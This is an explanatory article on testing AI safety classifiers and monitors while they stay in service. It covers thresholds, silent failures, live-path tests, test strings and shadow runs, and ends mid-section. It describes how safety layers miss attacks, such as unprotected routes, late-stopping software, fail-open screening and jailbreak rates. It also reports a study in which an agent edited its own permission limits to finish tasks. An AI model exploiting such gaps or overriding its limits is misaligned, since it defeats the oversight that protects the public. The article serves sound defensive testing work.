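# Testing Safety Classifiers and Monitors in Deployed AI Systems Without Disabling Them

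## What a safety layer is and how it can fail unnoticed

A safety layer is any component around an AI model that blocks, flags or logs harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past this training, so the larger companies put further software between the model and the public. Most of this software is safety classifiers and monitors. A safety classifier is a learned model that scores text or actions for harm and triggers a block or a flag when the score passes a threshold. A monitor checks the guarded model's behavior, live or afterwards, and raises alerts for people to follow up.

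Nearly all traffic is harmless, and a safety layer that has stopped working lets harmless traffic through just as a working one does. A failure can therefore go unnoticed unless the operator tests the layer. The operator needs to do this while the layer is running, because switching it off to examine it, or to see what gets through without it, would remove the protection while the public is still using the product.

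### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose someone types a chemistry question into a public chatbot. The live path is the route the question takes through the deployed system, with the settings that apply at that moment. It begins with a check on who is asking. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put access controls first in a chain of four layers because some customers need different safeguards from the general public. The plan is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

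The next component is an input classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the design on which Anthropic based its deployed safeguards. They listed permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. The input classifier scores the whole prompt. If the score is too high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model starts to write.

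The output classifier has the harder job, because users expect the answer to appear as the model produces it. It computes a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). Write *p*ₜ for the score after token *t*: an estimate, from the first *t* tokens alone, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. With a threshold τ, the system stops the answer at the first token for which

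*p*ₜ > τ

so the highest score that the answer reaches at any point decides the matter. Whatever came before that token has already gone to the user. The same approach exists outside Anthropic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an openly downloadable guard model that computes a verdict for every point of the answer in a single pass. Its predecessor wrote out a label after processing the whole exchange, and producing a label at each token would have multiplied the running cost by the label's length.

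The user gets the answer if no score crosses the threshold, and usually gets a block if one does. A milder option is to switch to a less capable model, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it had Fable 5 hand over to Opus 5 for biology requests that could serve good or bad ends.

The system then logs the exchange, and a slower monitor may review the log later. Nobody is waiting for the result, so this monitor can use a bigger model. The 2024 plan had a small model scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, and Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 described offline classifiers more powerful than the real-time ones. Relying too much on this last stage would be a mistake, though. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company has de-emphasised offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse because the results were not actionable enough. By contrast,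 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* extends offline monitoring to most use of AI agents by the company's own staff.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rearranged the middle of the chain into two stages. The first uses little compute to score every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the second, which uses more compute and makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only escalates. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a score. The probe adds almost no compute because the model computes those numbers anyway, but it ties the safety layer to one particular model.

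### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A demand is an event the layer should act on. A miss is a demand it fails to act on, and the miss rate is the share of demands missed. A false alarm is a block or flag on something harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as in this invented example of a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of which are demands.

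| Threshold | Demands stopped | Demands missed | Miss rate | False alarms | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 100 | 170 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 500 | 590 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 3% | 3,800 | 3,897 |

The false alarms in the lower two rows correspond to rates from real systems. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and Sharma and colleagues' earlier system added refusals on 0.38% of production traffic.

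During normal operation, the operator can see only the last column, which is one reason developers often set thresholds by how the classifier treats harmless traffic. For example, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted one classifier until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then had people attack the system to learn what got through. Anthropic calls its allowance for error on Fable 5 a "safety margin" and made it wider than on earlier models, which meant blocking more harmless requests.

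Measuring a miss rate requires deliberate attacks or careful review. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so roughly one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone also got past the classifiers. That miss rate is for one collection of attacks, and another could give a quite different number.

The same trade-off appears when people have to read the alerts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reviews Anthropic's August 2026 account of how it monitors internal use. A second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, leaving about 50 cases a week for staff to examine. In two instances, it also discarded most of the true alarms.

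### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is that one of the routes to a model has no safety layer. A company may offer the same model through its own website, several cloud providers and internal tools, and engineers have to connect the safety layer to each one. Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked its biological classifiers for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

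A layer can also be present but broken. While outside testers were attacking the system of Sharma and colleagues, one report appeared to show a completely successful attack. The researchers traced it to an implementation error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had scored the text correctly, but the software that should have stopped the answer acted too late. More training data would not have fixed this. A crash is a similar kind of failure, and its effect depends on whether the system returns an error or answers without protection. Anthropic considers any period of unprotected answers worse than a period when a jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions is circulating, and it expects unprotected periods to be rare.

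Drift is a change in traffic, or in the model that a classifier depends on, that makes earlier test results unreliable even though the safety layer and its thresholds have not changed. For example, users may arrive with new subjects and vocabulary, or the developer may update the guarded model, which changes the activations that a probe takes as input. The layer may still work well, but the old test results are no longer good evidence that it does.

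Some layers were never able to recognise certain kinds of harm. The output classifier of the first-generation system received only the answer, so however well it was trained, it could not identify answers that look innocent alone and are harmful only in light of the request. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to cover this gap. Cunningham and colleagues found that it did not always do so, and replaced the two classifiers with a single one that scores the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old arrangement and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but because the second count includes only two vulnerabilities, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller.

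Whether a test can reveal a failure depends on which of these it is.

| Failure | Test cases through the live layer | Test of a copy | Suspension under controls | Search for misses in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from a route | Yes, if the cases take that route | No | Yes, if done on that route: switching off changes nothing | Yes, if the sample includes that route |
| Software or settings fault | Yes, if the cases trigger it | Only if the copy has the same fault | Yes, if results with and without the layer are compared | Yes, if it causes enough misses |
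| Drift | Only with up-to-date cases | Only with recent traffic and the current model | Only with up-to-date cases | Yes |
| Never could recognise the demand | Only if the tester thinks of that kind | Same limit, but room for many more attempts | Only if the tester thinks of that kind | Only if the reviewer can recognise it |

Anthropic already runs a test of the kind in the first column. It regularly sends identical sets of prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checks that all three block the same content. This should catch a missing or broken layer on any of them. The test would miss content that all three wrongly allow, and faults on any route to the models that it doesn't cover.

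### Why normal operation does not reveal them

In the middle row of the first table, the operator counts 590 blocks on an ordinary day. If the classifier could no longer recognise any real demands but kept raising its usual false alarms, the count would fall to 500. If the layer stopped covering a route that carries 1% of the traffic, the count would fall by about six. The difference between a weekday and a weekend could hide either change. Anyone counting blocks would notice at once if they stopped entirely, but none of the four failures has to cause that.

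On a small route there may be no count to watch. If demands arrive there at random, four times a year on average, the chance that a month passes without one is *e*^(−4/12), or about 72%. A layer that broke on the first of the month would then most likely end the month with no recorded misses, just like a working layer. Even when a demand does come, the miss leaves little trace, because the user got the answer they wanted and has no reason to complain.

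### The shutdown valve

Process engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a refinery or chemical plant, an emergency shutdown valve stands open in normal operation, perhaps for years, and has to close when sensors detect a dangerous condition. In that time the valve can seize or the actuator that moves it can fail without affecting the flow through the pipe. Engineers would call this a silent failure, a fault that shows no symptoms until the safety device is needed and does not act. They look for such faults with periodic checks called proof tests. The full proof test of a shutdown valve is to close it, which stops the plant.

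Engineers therefore use a partial stroke test, in which the control system moves the valve part of the way towards closed, checks that it moved, and opens it again while production continues. This reveals a seized valve or a dead actuator. It cannot show whether the valve would close fully and seal, so engineers still have to carry out the full test, but less often. A test's proof-test coverage is the share of possible silent failures it would reveal. Engineers have a formula for how a partial test with a given coverage changes the chance that the valve fails when it is needed.

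The partial test may move the valve too far and shut the plant down by accident. Operators worry about this enough that many partial-stroke systems go unused after installation. Some plants fit a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from moving past a set point, but the valve cannot close in a real emergency while the stop is in place. Engineers disagree about whether that is acceptable.

An AI safety layer has the same structure as a plant's shutdown system. The text it receives takes the place of the plant's sensors, the score and its threshold take the place of the logic unit that decides, and the software that stops the answer takes the place of the valve. The 128-token error was in the software that stops the answer. A full test is less disruptive in an AI system because blocking one test request doesn't affect other users' conversations, so an operator can test a classifier all the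 way from text to block as often as they like. But a correct block is weaker evidence about the next dangerous request than a successful valve test is about the valve's next use, because people can word such requests in endlessly many ways and a valve makes the same movement every time.

### Access points and bypasses

A tester needs an access point, which is a place in the system where they can insert test cases (inputs for which they know the correct response) or read the layer's decision. An ordinary customer account is an access point that exercises everything between the customer and the model, but the tester may be unable to tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. A connection directly in front of the output classifier shows that component's behavior more clearly but skips the parts before it.

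A bypass is an authorised, deliberate suspension of a safety layer for testing or maintenance. It normally comes with a compensating measure, a substitute protection that applies while the layer is off. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, safety testing might require looser safeguards, and careful vetting of the partner would then serve as the "compensating control". The company's exemptions for customers work in a similar way, but they are for use rather than testing. One life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and since November 2025 large organisations have received them person by person.

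Many tests that involve a bypass don't test the safety layer itself. In one trial in the February *Risk Report*, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The trial helps estimate how much harm a miss could do, but not how often misses happen. To investigate that, Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that works across a fixed set of eight harmful questions, and they have to attack the model with its classifiers running. Even excellent tests of a model without its safeguards don't show a developer whether its classifiers were running on a given day.

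### Four views and what divides them

One view is that operators should send test cases through the live layer, because only it has the actual settings and faults. Another is that they should test a copy running beside the live system, where they can try any number of dangerous inputs without affecting the protection of real users. A third is that operators may bypass the layer, on a restricted route and with compensating measures, to find faults that stay hidden while it is running. A fourth is that invented test cases can't be trusted at all, so operators should search real traffic for requests that the layer wrongly let through.

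The disagreement depends on two questions. The first is what a passed test shows about a learned component. If a classifier that blocks a thousand test cases will very probably block the next real request it should block, a modest set of test cases on the live path may be enough. If it could easily miss that request, searching through real traffic becomes hard to avoid. The second question is whether testing weakens the protection it checks. Any bypass can stay in place after it is no longer needed, a special route for test cases also has to be secured, and a leaked set of test cases could help an attacker. Whether someone sees starting with a copy of the system as needless caution or as the only responsible choice depends largely on how seriously they take these dangers.

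## The case for sending test cases through the live layer

Functional safety engineers work on equipment that must act correctly to prevent an accident, such as an emergency shutdown valve. They prefer to test the whole chain from sensor to valve, because the chain can fail even when every part passes its own test. For example, a sensor may read the pressure correctly and a valve may close smoothly, but the plant has no protection if the sensor is wired to a different valve.

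The same reasoning supports testing an AI safety layer on the live path. Testing the classifier alone leaves out the route, the settings, the log and the software that stops the answer. A test case sent along the live path covers them all, so the tester doesn't have to guess which one is broken.

Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked their biological classifiers. A single test case sent through a contractor's account could have revealed this on the first day, but no test of the classifiers elsewhere could have.

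Cunningham and colleagues came to a similar view from experience. While developing their classifiers and having outsiders attack them, they found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. They consider end-to-end testing essential because coding mistakes and wrong settings can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. Their account is good evidence that these faults occur at a company that puts a lot of work into its safeguards, but they don't report how many they found, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often such faults occur.

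*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) is a translation of an assessment catalog first published in German in 2021. For each risk, the catalog separates measures for the data, the AI component, the software that contains it, and the system's operation. It also has separate risk areas for functional safety and for intercepting the model's errors. An auditor who follows this structure therefore has to assess more than the AI component.

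### One test from start to finish

Suppose an operator wants to test the output classifier on the route that a cloud provider's customers use. A separate test system picks a test case and records its text, the route, the time and the expected result, in this case a block for biological content. This record is a hidden label that stays in the test system. If it traveled with the request, some component might treat labeled requests differently, and the operator would learn little about how the system handles customers' requests.

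The test system sends the request through an ordinary customer account on that route. It also sends a harmless request of similar length and style, which should get an answer. Without this second request, a suspended account or a classifier that blocks everything would look like a pass.

The test system then has to identify the kind of response it received. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways in which the company's API can decline a request. When a classifier blocks an answer, the response ends with "refusal" as its stop reason. A request that fails the API's input checks returns an error code. When the model itself declines, the customer gets ordinary text. Only the "refusal" stop reason is evidence that the classifier acted, so a tester who checks only that no harmful answer came back could pass a system whose classifier is missing.

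A block can be easy to overlook because it arrives as a successful response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns customers that monitoring based on error rates will never detect a block. The response usually includes a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", which the test system can compare with its hidden label. Some refusals always have an empty category, so an empty field isn't necessarily a fault.

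Customers can also have the API pass blocked requests to another model. After it passes one on, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. A tester who reused the conversation could get an answer and record a miss, even though the request never reached the model under test. Testers can avoid this error by turning the option off and starting a new conversation for each test case.

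If the classifier misses the test case, a harmful answer will start to come back. The operator therefore needs a stop, a component that receives the answer in the customer's place, measures it and deletes it before a person or another program can use it. The stop has to come after everything else on the live path. If it came earlier, it might cut off an answer that the safety layer should have blocked, and the test would hide a miss. The test system can also compare the last token received with the point where the log shows a flag, which would reveal whether the block came too late and would have exposed the 128-token error.

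The test system then looks for the exchange in the log and checks that any alert reached the people who should handle it. For an offline monitor, this step is the whole test, because the monitor doesn't change what the user receives.

Finally, the test system removes its own cases from the count of blocks and reverses any penalties against the test account. On Anthropic's API, every refused request counts towards the account's usage limits. The company also charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, including those in the biological category, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An operator that suspends accounts for repeated harmful requests might eventually suspend the test account, and every test case would then go unanswered because of the suspension rather than the classifier. Exempting the account in advance would be easier than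 correcting the records afterwards, but the system would then treat test traffic differently from customer traffic.

The operator switches nothing off during this test. The classifier keeps scoring everyone else's traffic, and if it misses a test case, the resulting answer reaches only the stop.

### Harmless test strings

A test case doesn't have to be dangerous. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) presents the best-known harmless one, a program of 68 printable characters that antivirus products treat as a virus but that only prints a line of text. EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, developed it with other antivirus researchers because ordinary users kept asking for viruses, either to check that they had installed their software properly or to rehearse their company's response to an infection. EICAR compares using a real virus for this to setting fire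 to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

Before the researchers agreed on this file, most antivirus companies had their own test files, which other companies' products ignored. With a common file, a customer can test any product that supports it without the manufacturer's help. EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within another archive, so users can check how deeply their scanner unpacks archives.

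The file tests more of the live path if it arrives the way a real virus would. AMTSO, an association that sets standards for testing security software, has a web page for this. *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* starts downloading the file as soon as someone opens the page, imitating a website that infects its visitors. If the file reaches the visitor's computer, the protection is either wrongly configured or below industry practice.

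Spam filters have an equivalent test. In *The GTUBE*, Apache SpamAssassin asks developers of spam filters to add a rule that recognises a particular 68-byte string in the body of an email. The sample message, *Test spam mail (GTUBE)* (2003), tells users to send it from an account outside their own network. Mail sent from inside the network might never pass through the filter that handles outside mail.

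Anthropic had something similar for a time. In 2025, its *Handle streaming refusals* included a long string that developers could send as a prompt to get a refusal. The string was meant to help customers test how their applications handled a refusal, and Anthropic did not state whether the classifier produced the response. If a simple text match produced the refusal, customers would have received it even with the classifier missing. The string therefore tested the customer's software but may have tested little of Anthropic's safety layer.

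A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer includes the string and gives no replacement. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that the string had stopped working by that month. Because it was public, outsiders could use it to make other people's applications refuse harmless requests.

An operator who wants to use an agreed test string for a safety layer must decide which component should recognise it. A text match placed before the classifier is simple and reliable. It would show that the route has a safety layer and that blocking and logging work, but it would not test the classifier. Training the classifier to recognise the string would at least show that it is running and that its scores reach the software that stops the answer.

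An output classifier is also hard to test because it acts only on what the model writes, and the model may refuse a harmful test prompt. A developer could get around this by adding an invented, harmless subject to the list of restricted content, such as the care of an imaginary animal. The model would have no reason to refuse a question about it, so the classifier would have an answer to block. This would test almost the whole chain without producing anything dangerous, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier can recognise instructions for a weapon.

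### Realistic test cases

A realistic harmful request also tests whether the classifier can tell it apart from the many harmless questions that resemble it. It can reveal a wrong threshold too. An agreed string would probably score close to 1, so the system would block it whether the threshold was 0.6 or 0.9. A test case that scores 0.7 would reveal a change from one to the other, because the system would block it only at the lower threshold. A good test set therefore needs cases that are hard to classify.

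Airports have long used realistic test cases on the security officers who screen bags. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The officer has to spot it, and learns right afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require the system. At many airports, officers who detect too few of the projected threats have to retrain and pass an exam before they can return to work.

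Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the images at one European airport, where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats on average. For the study, 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from 14 X-ray machines, with at least 12 ratings per image. They considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

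Unrealistic threats are likely easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. They still consider the system useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

An operator can use the block rate on AI test cases in the same way. If a classifier blocks 88% of a fixed set, its miss rate on real demands may be well above 12%. But if the block rate falls to 80% after an update, something has still changed for the worse. This comparison is useful as long as the developer doesn't tune the classifier to the fixed set. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to this overfitting, and recommend regular attacks by people as well.

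The airport results also suggest how to make test cases more realistic. Screeners found a fault with 65% of the images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those that showed one inside a bag. A dangerous question in an otherwise empty conversation resembles a threat in a tray, so testers could place it in the kind of longer exchange that real users have. They would also need to choose carefully where to insert it. The computer adds the threat after the machine has scanned the bag, so projection tests the screener but not the scanner. Inserting a test answer directly in front of an output classifier likewise leaves the earlier parts of the system untested.

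Inserted test cases may also improve the work of people who review alerts. Searchers tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets and gave feedback on them, students found more of the other targets, with hardly any more false alarms. Spreading 50 extra displays through the session worked about as well as presenting a block of them in the middle. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

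If a company's staff read dozens of flagged conversations a week, inserting a few test cases might have the same effect. But when students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Reviewers who regularly see test cases about biology may therefore get better at spotting biology cases without becoming much more alert to anything else. Reading conversations as an expert is also very different from looking for letters as a student, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

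Realistic test cases are harder to produce and keep than a harmless string, and the law limits what harmful material a tester may hold.

### Counting attempts as well as outcomes

A test case that never reaches the safety layer can look like a success. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an example from Dispach, software for running AI agents (models that use tools to act on a user's behalf). Dispach comes with a test in which an agent reads six hostile web pages, and a gate is supposed to block risky actions that result. In three runs on two models, none of the six pages succeeded. But the models never attempted an action that the gate could block, so the result would have been the same without it.

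A chatbot's output classifier can go untested in the same way. If the model refuses every test request, the classifier scores only refusals, so a perfect result doesn't show whether the classifier would block a harmful answer. The test system has to record how often the model began a harmful answer as well as how often the classifier blocked one.

In their main experiment, Hossain and Mahmud tested a different safeguard and counted both attempted and successful violations. Dispach lets agents edit their own settings, including settings that limit what they may do. With no protection, a model called gpt-5.6-luna made a forbidden change in 25 of 72 trials, often because this was the shortest way to do what the user had asked. The researchers then added a fixed software rule that refuses such changes. Across 167 trials with the rule in place, two models attempted a forbidden change in 65 and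 succeeded in none. Without those attempts, the lack of successful changes would not have shown whether the rule worked.

Several of their precautions would suit tests of a safety layer. Before using any model, they made each forbidden change on a scratch copy without the rule, to confirm that it could take effect. They judged success from the saved file because, in one case, the model's reply contradicted it. They also excluded trials that failed before the model had done anything. An operator who counted a timeout as a block would credit the safety layer with a block it hadn't made. However, the rule they tested is ordinary code that refuses a listed change every time. If a learned classifier blocked 65 requests, that would be weaker evidence that it would block the next one.

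The wording of the test cases also mattered. The researchers compared their rule with written instructions in the agent's prompt. Instructions that named the forbidden settings reduced forbidden changes from 17 of 36 to none when requests used those names. They didn't help when requests described only a goal, where the count was 10 of 36 with the instructions and 8 of 36 without them. Instructions that described the forbidden effects produced the opposite pattern. A tester who wrote test cases in the same wording as the instructions would have missed the failures.

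These figures come from only six different requests of each kind, and a trained classifier may generalise better than an instruction in a prompt. Even so, test cases written from the same list of restricted content as a classifier's training examples could make the classifier look better than it is, which is a reason to have someone else write them.

The test system can have faults of its own. When the researchers recorded exactly what Dispach sent to the models, they found that after an agent's first action, the software placed the user's request after the actions taken in response to it, although the saved conversations looked normal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 remarked in 23 of 36 replies that the change had come before the user's request, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 4 of 36. A tester who compared the two models without knowing about the fault could have blamed a model for what the software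 did. A live test should therefore record exactly what is sent to the model.

### How often to test

Process engineers have a formula for the value of frequent tests. Suppose that silent failures occur at random, at a constant rate λ, and that a test after every interval *T* finds any failure and leads to an immediate repair. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next, so its average is

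λ*T*/2

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the device will be broken when a demand arrives at a random moment.

Few tests reveal every fault. Let *C* be the proof-test coverage, and suppose that a full overhaul after every longer interval *M* finds whatever the routine tests leave behind. Routine tests deal with failures that occur at the rate *C*λ, while the rest, at the rate (1 − *C*)λ, wait for the overhaul. The average becomes approximately

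*C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*M*/2

Suppose a safety layer fails silently once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year. Routine tests cover 80% of these failures, and the operator overhauls the layer every year. The failures that the tests don't cover add 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/2, or 5%, to the average probability that the layer is down, however often the tests run. With monthly tests, the covered failures add 0.8 × 0.5 × (1/12)/2, or about 1.7%, for a total of 6.7%. With daily tests they add only 0.05%, for a total of 5.1%, so testing thirty times as often removes about a quarter of the risk.

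| Routine tests | Coverage | Full overhaul | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yearly | 25% |
| Monthly | 80% | Yearly | 6.7% |
| Daily | 80% | Yearly | 5.1% |
| Monthly | 95% | Yearly | 3.2% |
| Daily | 95% | Yearly | 1.3% |
| Daily | 80% | Every three months | 1.3% |

The figure in the first row is slightly too high because the approximation becomes less accurate over long intervals; the exact figure is 21%. The table still strongly supports live tests. Going from no routine tests to a monthly one removes most of the risk, and testing with a harmless string has almost no downside. After that, an operator gains more from better test cases or more frequent overhauls than from running the same test cases more often. For example, monthly tests with 95% coverage do better than daily tests with 80%.

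Daily tests are worth much less if nobody is ready to act on a failed one. If engineers take a week to repair each fault the tests find, and the service stays open without protection in the meantime, the repair time adds 0.8 × 0.5 × (1/52), or about 0.8%. That is fourteen times what the wait for the next daily test adds.

The formula assumes that faults occur randomly at a constant rate, which suits a corroding valve better than software. Software usually breaks when someone changes it, such as by updating the guarded model, adjusting a threshold or opening a route through another cloud provider. An operator should therefore run the test cases immediately after every such change, as well as on a schedule. The formula also assumes that demands arrive independently of faults. Attackers who find an unprotected route may return to it and tell others, and the layer would then miss a larger share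 of demands than the formula predicts.

Some misses come from weaknesses a classifier has had since its first day, such as an inability to recognise a certain kind of harm, rather than from faults that appear over time. Frequent tests can't shorten how long these weaknesses last. Suppose the layer misses 10% of demands even when working as designed. With daily tests and the 5.1% from the table, its overall miss rate would be about 14.5%.

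The 80% figure was only an illustration. Coverage is much harder to estimate for a set of AI test cases than for a valve test, because an engineer can list the ways a valve might fail and work out how many the test would reveal, but nobody can list all the ways to word a dangerous request. A harmless string probably covers most cases of missing classifiers and broken connections, but almost none of drift. Realistic test cases cover more drift if testers keep them up to date.

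The overhaul would have to find what the routine cases miss, which probably means reviewing every route and setting and having skilled people attack the system over a long period. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, making about 198,000 attempts and finding one serious vulnerability. They reached the system through a special model name that didn't use up their credits, so they could have missed a setting that was wrong only under the customers' model name. To include the customers' route in an overhaul of that size, an operator would have to accept a similar number of attacks on the public service and have a way to stop every answer that got through.

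## The case for testing a copy beside the live system

When an operator tests a copy of the safety layer, harmful answers that get past the copy can't reach customers, so the operator doesn't have to catch them on the public service. Testers can make 198,000 attempts on the copy, or ten times as many, while the live layer keeps scoring real traffic at its usual settings.

Testers can also use more dangerous material on a copy. They can give its output classifier a harmful answer directly, even if the model would have refused to write it.

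Testers can also break a copy on purpose, which would be useful with Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and answers. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, the platform skips the screening and processes the request anyway. An operator can cut the connection to Model Armor in a copy of its application to find out whether anyone gets an alert. Doing this on the live system would leave customers' traffic unscreened.

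### Running the classifier alone

The simplest arrangement is to run only the classifier, without a model that generates text, at an endpoint (a network address to which programs send requests). The tester sends a text, states whether to treat it as a prompt or an answer, and gets back a decision or a score.

AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) documents such an endpoint for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the safety filters Amazon offers its cloud customers. The tester names a guardrail (a saved set of filter settings) and its version. The response lists what the guardrail detected, how confident it was, and whether it intervened. Meanwhile, the live guardrail keeps blocking. But the tester has to name the right version. One example in the documentation uses "DRAFT", and testing a draft gives good evidence about the live guardrail only if the two have the same settings.

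AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer call that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and never blocks anything. Testers can use the scores to see how close a text came to any threshold they choose. However, the call doesn't use a saved guardrail, so it can test Amazon's detectors but can't reveal a mistake in the customer's own settings.

Model Armor has a similar endpoint, which reports violations and leaves the caller to act on them. Google Cloud sets a default limit of 1,200 calls a minute for each customer project, so 198,000 attempts would take under three hours. Testers should run them in a separate project, because a large test could use up the allowance it shares with live screening.

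For a system with a probe, like the final system from Cunningham and colleagues, the copy has to include the guarded model as well as the classifier, because the probe needs that model's activations. The model would have to process each test answer but not generate it.

### Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay, the operator takes a sample of logged exchanges, removes personal details, and runs the sample through the copy. The operator then compares the copy's decisions with the recorded ones, or with the judgments of human reviewers. The operator can rerun the same sample after every change and compare the results across many versions.

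The results depend on whose traffic was recorded. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems each refused 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat test overstated both refusal rates and did not show that one was nearly twice the other. An operator's own recent logs should predict its refusal rate better than a public dataset.

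Even a recent log can't show how people would have reacted to a different decision. Someone the new version would have blocked might have given up or reworded the request until it worked, but the log contains only what they did when the old version let them through.

### Running a new version in shadow

A shadow run sends current traffic to both the old and the new version of the classifier, including each request and the model's answer as it is being written. The old version's decisions take effect as usual, while the new version's are only logged. A program compares the two sets of decisions and sends the disagreements to reviewers. Customers keep their existing protection while the operator learns how the new version would have handled the same traffic.

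Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests, and its probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which uses more compute. The system needed about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier they had tried earlier, which makes it easier for an operator to run two versions side by side.

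The researchers compare the 0.05% with the first-generation system's 0.38%, which probably gives the new design too much credit. Their own implementation of the first-generation design produced the 0.073% above, so most of the drop from 0.38% probably has other causes, such as a different threshold or different traffic.

The flag rate also contains no information about misses, which the researchers measured separately by having people attack the system.

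### What 200 disagreements reveal

The invented service from earlier handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of which are demands. Its current classifier blocks 590 exchanges, including 90 demands. The operator runs a new version in shadow for a day, and the two versions disagree on 200 exchanges.

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 470, including 87 demands | 120, including 3 demands |
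| Old version allows | 80, including 6 demands | 999,330, including 4 demands |

Reviewers read only the 200 and find that the new version would have stopped six demands that the old one missed, but would have missed three that the old one stopped. It would also have avoided 117 false alarms and added 74 new ones. Without reading the other 999,800 exchanges, the operator learns that the new version would have stopped three more demands that day, with 43 fewer false alarms.

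The evidence on false alarms is fairly strong, because chance alone would rarely split 191 of them as unevenly as 117 to 74. The evidence on demands is weak, because even if the two versions were equally good at stopping them, the new one would lead by six to three or more about a quarter of the time. A longer shadow run would help, since a single day supplies few demands.

Reviewers also need to be careful with the 120 exchanges that only the old version blocked. If the old version cut an answer off partway, the new version scored only the part before the cut and might have blocked the answer a sentence later. The operator can settle this by having a copy of the model finish the answer in a closed test environment.

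Reviewers could not find the four demands in the bottom right cell by checking the 200 exchanges, however carefully. Both versions allowed those four demands, so they look the same as the 999,326 harmless exchanges around them. If both versions had missed 400 demands instead of four, the reviewers would have received the same 200 exchanges, but the new version's miss rate would have been 81% instead of 7%.

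An operator can reduce these shared misses by comparing classifiers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores on a collection of jailbreak attempts agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. A probe running in shadow beside an ordinary classifier should therefore expose more of the classifier's misses than a retrained version of that classifier would, though some requests would still get past both.

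### Uber's guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber combines these methods. The guardrail keeps each of the company's customer-facing agents to its own job. For example, it stops a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice. A language model compares each request and each answer with a description of what the agent may do, then outputs a single token meaning allow or block.

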